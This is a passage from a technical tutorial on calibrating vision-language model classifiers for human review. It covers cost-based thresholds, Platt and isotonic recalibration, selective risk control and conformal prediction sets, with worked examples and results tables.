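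If a reviewer can check only 10% of the images, the best choice is to send 100 images from the lowest-scoring group, about 80 of which will be misclassified. Overconfidence doesn't affect this choice, because any other scores that put the images in the same order would select from the same group. Setting the threshold doesn't require labelled images, since the user only has to find the score that a tenth of the images fall below.

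This assumes all errors are equally serious. If they aren't, the reviewer should start with the images that have the highest expected loss, which is the chance of an error times the loss it would cause. A 10% chance of losing 50 then comes before a 30% chance of losing 5, so the reviewer needs calibrated probabilities even with a fixed budget.

Now suppose there is no fixed budget, but each review costs 1, each accepted error costs 5, and the reviewer catches every error. Accepting a label with a chance $e$ of being wrong costs $5e$ on average, and reviewing it costs 1. The image should therefore go to review if $e$ is above 0.2, which means accepting labels with a confidence of at least 0.8. (If the reviewer caught only 80% of errors, reviewing would be worthwhile only above $e = 0.25$.)

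A user who treats the scores as probabilities of being correct will accept the middle group, because 0.90 is above 0.8. But 30% of the labels in that group are wrong, so the whole group should go to review.

| Policy | Images reviewed | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 226 | 1,130 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Threshold of 0.8 on the original score | 200 | 66 | 530 |
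| Threshold of 0.8 after recalibration | 400 | 6 | 430 |
| Review only the errors | 226 | 0 | 226 |

Miscalibration therefore adds 100 to the total loss, despite the high AUROC. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this added loss in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. With the losses assumed here, each image on the wrong side of the threshold adds five times the distance between its group's accuracy and 0.8. That is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for each of the 200 images in the middle group.

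The lowest group adds nothing to the loss, because its images go to review whether their confidence is 0.5 or 0.2. Yet it accounts for 60% of the ECE of 0.10. ECE is therefore a poor measure of the loss from miscalibration, which depends on whether errors in confidence move images across the threshold.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also prove that recalibrating the score and then applying the cost-based threshold gives the best decisions possible from that score alone. If accuracy never falls as the score rises, moving the threshold on the original score works equally well. In the example, any threshold above 0.90 and up to 0.99 gives the cost of 430. Finding such a threshold takes the same labelled data as recalibration, but recalibrated probabilities remain usable if the costs change.

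Better ranking can lower the cost further. Suppose half of the middle group are clear photographs whose labels are always right, and the other half are drawings whose labels are right 40% of the time. A detector that separates them lets the user accept the 100 photographs, which lowers the total cost from 430 to 330. Recalibration alone can't achieve this reduction. The cost-based decision therefore benefits from both properties, because calibration puts the threshold in the right place and the quality of the ranking limits how much any threshold can save.

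### Turning a detector's score into a probability

Most of the detectors described earlier don't output calibrated probabilities, but the user can convert their scores in four steps:

1. Compute the detector's score for labelled images that neither the VLM nor the detector has used.
2. Record whether the VLM's label for each image is right.
3. Fit a curve from the score to the chance that the label is right, using Platt scaling or isotonic regression.
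4. Apply the curve to new images and accept labels with a probability above the cost-based threshold.

In the earlier TrustVLM example, a dog photograph had a score of 1.68 and a wolf drawing that CLIP labelled "dog" had 1.28. Suppose Platt scaling gives

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\kappa) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(10\kappa-14))}.$$

The photograph's label then has a 94% chance of being right, and the drawing's label has a 23% chance. An 80% chance corresponds to a score of about 1.54, so the user accepts the photograph's label and reviews the drawing's.

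Platt scaling keeps the ranking and the AUROC if the fitted curve rises with the score. Isotonic regression can give many images the same probability, and scikit-learn's guide *Probability calibration* warns that these ties can change AUROC. Ties also make it unclear which images to review when the review budget covers only some of them. Using the original score to break ties solves both problems.

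The guide recommends Platt scaling for small samples and describes isotonic regression as at least as good with more than about 1,000 samples. Platt scaling also suits two of the detectors, ViLU and LMN, particularly well. ViLU's weighted loss distorts its logit by what amounts to a constant shift, which Platt scaling can remove. LMN's target curve is almost exactly a Platt curve. If a model followed that target perfectly with $\lambda=0.05$, Platt scaling applied directly to its confidence, with a multiplier of 20 and a shift of −10, would calibrate it.

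In practice the detectors won't match their training objectives this closely, so the recalibrated probabilities still need testing. But one score can improve both calibration and ranking, as Ren and Chandra's regression on 12 runs did on HERBench.

### Why each step needs its own labels

Prompt learning, detector training, recalibration and final testing should each use different labelled images. A model usually does better on images it has trained on, so its scores for them are misleading. The scikit-learn documentation warns that a calibrator fitted on such scores gives probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

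Even a detector that needs no training has this problem. Suppose TrustVLM averages four dog images into a prototype, and any two dog images have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Because each of the four is part of the average, its similarity with the prototype is 0.84, while a new dog image's is only 0.72. Recalibrating on the original four images would make the new image's label look much more doubtful than it is.

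Splitting 16 labelled images per class into separate sets is hardest for tasks with few classes. EuroSAT's ten classes give 160 images, or 40 for each of the four steps if they are divided equally. If the system accepts all 40 test images and gets them all right, the true error rate could still be as high as 7.2% at 95% confidence. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 4,000 images per step, which is plenty for fitting one curve.

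The user can save labels by skipping steps. Zero-shot CLIP needs no labels for prompt learning, and TrustVLM gained little from more than four images per class. On EuroSAT, using zero-shot CLIP with four images per class would leave 120 images for recalibration and testing.

Cross-validation can also make better use of a small labelled set. With TrustVLM, one could compare each labelled image with a prototype made from the other images in its class, then fit the calibration curve to all the resulting scores. Every image then serves as both reference and calibration data, but is left out of the prototype used to score it. The final test still needs images that were used for neither purpose.

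### Guaranteeing an error rate

Some users have neither a review budget nor a known cost, but want no more than, say, 2% of accepted labels to be wrong. A confidence threshold doesn't set this error rate directly. As Luo and colleagues point out, accepting only predictions with confidence above 0.8 keeps the error rate below 20% if confidence is perfectly calibrated. The actual rate is usually much lower (1% in the cost example) because many accepted predictions have confidence well above 0.8.

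Selective risk control sets the threshold directly from the error rate. The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) needs a score and a set of labelled images. It tries a threshold, counts the errors among the accepted images, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If this upper bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to accept more images. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

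If $k$ of $m$ accepted images are wrong, the upper bound $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance that the bound is wrong. With no errors, this simplifies to $(1-b)^m=\delta$. Showing an error rate below 2% with 95% confidence therefore takes 149 accepted images with no errors, because $0.98^{149}$ is just under 0.05. It takes 236 if one is wrong and 313 if two are. A system that accepts 60% of images would need about 250 labelled images to get 149 accepted ones.

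These numbers apply to a threshold chosen beforehand. Trying several thresholds on the same images gives more chances of a lucky result, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide $\delta$ by the number of steps in the search. With 1,000 labelled images, the search takes ten steps, and the number of accepted images required when none are misclassified rises from 149 to 263.

The method was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.5% accuracy, with about 5,000 images used to choose the thresholds and another 5,000 to test them. The bounds had a confidence level of 99.9%.

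| Target error rate | Test images accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

The method uses only the ranking, so TrustVLM's score would work without recalibration. A score that ranks better lets the user accept more images under the same guarantee. If a score ranks poorly, there may be no threshold that meets a strict target, as with EfficientNet-V2-XL's original confidence.

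### Returning several labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of accepting or rejecting a single label. Its guarantee is about coverage, which here means the share of sets that contain the right label, not the share of images the system answers.

The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. For each image in a calibration set of $n$ labelled images, compute one minus the probability of the correct class.
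2. Sort these numbers and take the one in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 images, this is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new image, return every class for which one minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

The photograph has probabilities of 0.88 for "dog" and 0.12 for "wolf". A cut-off of 0.90 returns both classes, because a class then needs a probability of at least 0.10. A cut-off of 0.85 raises that minimum to 0.15 and returns only "dog".

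Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among single-label sets. Suppose 600 of 1,000 images get one label, and 90 of those labels are wrong, while the other 400 images get larger sets that all contain the right label. Coverage is 91%, but 15% of the single labels are wrong. Conformal prediction is therefore useful when a person will choose from a shortlist, and selective risk control is useful when the system will act on one label.

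The shortlist can be long for zero-shot CLIP. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) reports shortlists averaging 5.5 labels at 90% coverage and 10.2 at 95%, over 15 datasets with ViT-B/16.

Adapting CLIP to the task makes the prediction sets smaller, but it also needs labels. In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) found that adaptation raised accuracy by 16.9 percentage points on average. But using the same labels to adapt the model and set the cut-off broke the coverage guarantee.

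*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) compares ways to use an average of 16 labelled images per class. It tests CLIP ViT-B/16 on 11 datasets with a target coverage of 90%, repeating each experiment with 50 random calibration sets.

| Use of the labels | Average coverage | Runs with at least 89.5% | Mean set size | Median set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for the cut-off | 90.1% | 77.8% | 4.8 | 4.5 |
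| Half for adaptation, half for the cut-off | 90.7% | 77.1% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| All for both, full conformal | 90.1% | 77.6% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| All for both, targeted full conformal | 90.7% | 81.8% | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Splitting the labels between adaptation and setting the cut-off was worthwhile here because adaptation halved the size of the prediction sets. However, coverage varied about 20% more between runs than when all the labels were used to set the cut-off.

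Full conformal prediction avoids the split. For each possible class, it adds the new image to the labelled set with that class as its label, refits the classifier, and checks whether the new image looks unusual among the others. This treats all images alike, so the same labels can serve both purposes. Refitting for every class would take about 500 seconds per ImageNet image with ordinary training. The targeted version cuts this to about 0.03 seconds by ruling out unlikely classes first and updating the classifier with a fast approximation. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu acknowledge that the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover this approximation, although the approximation made a negligible difference in their tests.

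### How calibration affects the sets

Split conformal prediction doesn't need calibrated probabilities for its coverage guarantee, but temperature scaling can change the size of its prediction sets. The effect depends on how the method scores each class. The procedure above uses the LAC score, which is one minus the probability of the class. The APS score adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the class being scored. RAPS is APS with a penalty that discourages large sets.

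*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) tested all three on ordinary image classifiers, using separate images to set the temperature and the cut-off. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP and other vision models, each with a classification layer trained on top. The table shows average set sizes before and after temperature scaling.

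| Model and data | Temperature | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 1.1 | 3.03 → 3.01 | 9.50 → 11.11 | 3.73 → 3.53 |
| DINOv2-B, ImageNet | 1.1 | 1.36 → 1.36 | 7.50 → 10.46 | 1.67 → 1.77 |

Temperature scaling hardly changed LAC's prediction sets but enlarged those of APS for all three models. LAC's sets can change only if scaling reorders class probabilities across images, which accounts for the small changes. With APS, a higher temperature moves probability into many unlikely classes. The cut-off also falls, but evidently not enough to keep those classes out of the sets.

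Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues found that, for zero-shot CLIP, temperatures below 1 made APS and RAPS prediction sets smaller and had no effect on LAC sets.

The larger sets can make coverage more even across classes. Coverage can be 90% overall but much lower for one class, and Dabah and Tirer found that temperature scaling reduced such differences for APS and RAPS. In the ResNet50 experiment, coverage in the worst 5% of classes missed the target by an average of 12.6 percentage points with APS before scaling and 9.0 after. For CLIP, Fillioux and colleagues found only a slight improvement, with the lowest coverage of any class rising from 55.6% to 56.4%.

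A user who wants both calibrated confidence and short lists can therefore use LAC, or set a separate temperature for each output. APS with a calibrated temperature makes more sense if poor coverage of some classes would be dangerous.

### When the guarantees fail

Both guarantees require the calibration images to be like the new ones. Selective risk control assumes independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration and new images carries no information. A change in the kind of images breaks both assumptions. Suppose 1% of accepted labels are wrong for photographs and 10% for sketches. A threshold set on photographs meets a 2% target, but if half of the accepted images are later sketches, the error rate rises to 5.5%.

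Fillioux and colleagues tested such changes by setting the cut-off on ordinary ImageNet photographs and measuring coverage on the ImageNet variants. Coverage with LAC and RAPS fell below the target for several models and variants. APS met or nearly met the target, but its prediction sets became much larger. APS isn't guaranteed to maintain coverage under other changes.

The guarantees can also fail or mislead in other ways:

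- **Changes to the system.** A new prompt or class name can change the probabilities for every image. The user then has to set the threshold or cut-off again.
- **Images of unknown classes.** No conformal set can contain the right label if its name isn't on the list, and selective risk control counts every such label as an error if the user accepts it.
- **Unlucky calibration sets.** Conformal coverage is guaranteed on average over calibration sets, so an individual set can fall short. In the comparison by Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, coverage was below 89.5% in about a fifth of the runs. Selective risk control limits the chance of this to $\delta$.
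- **Differences between groups.** Neither guarantee applies separately to each class or type of image. A 2% error rate overall can include a rare class with a 30% error rate.

Recalibrated probabilities have no guarantee of this kind, and a change in the data can make them wrong too. A fixed review budget keeps the workload constant, but more errors may go undetected if the images become harder to classify.

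Reviewers can miss such failures because they normally see only the images that the system flags. Checking a random sample of accepted labels as well would reveal a rising error rate and provide new labelled images for resetting the threshold.
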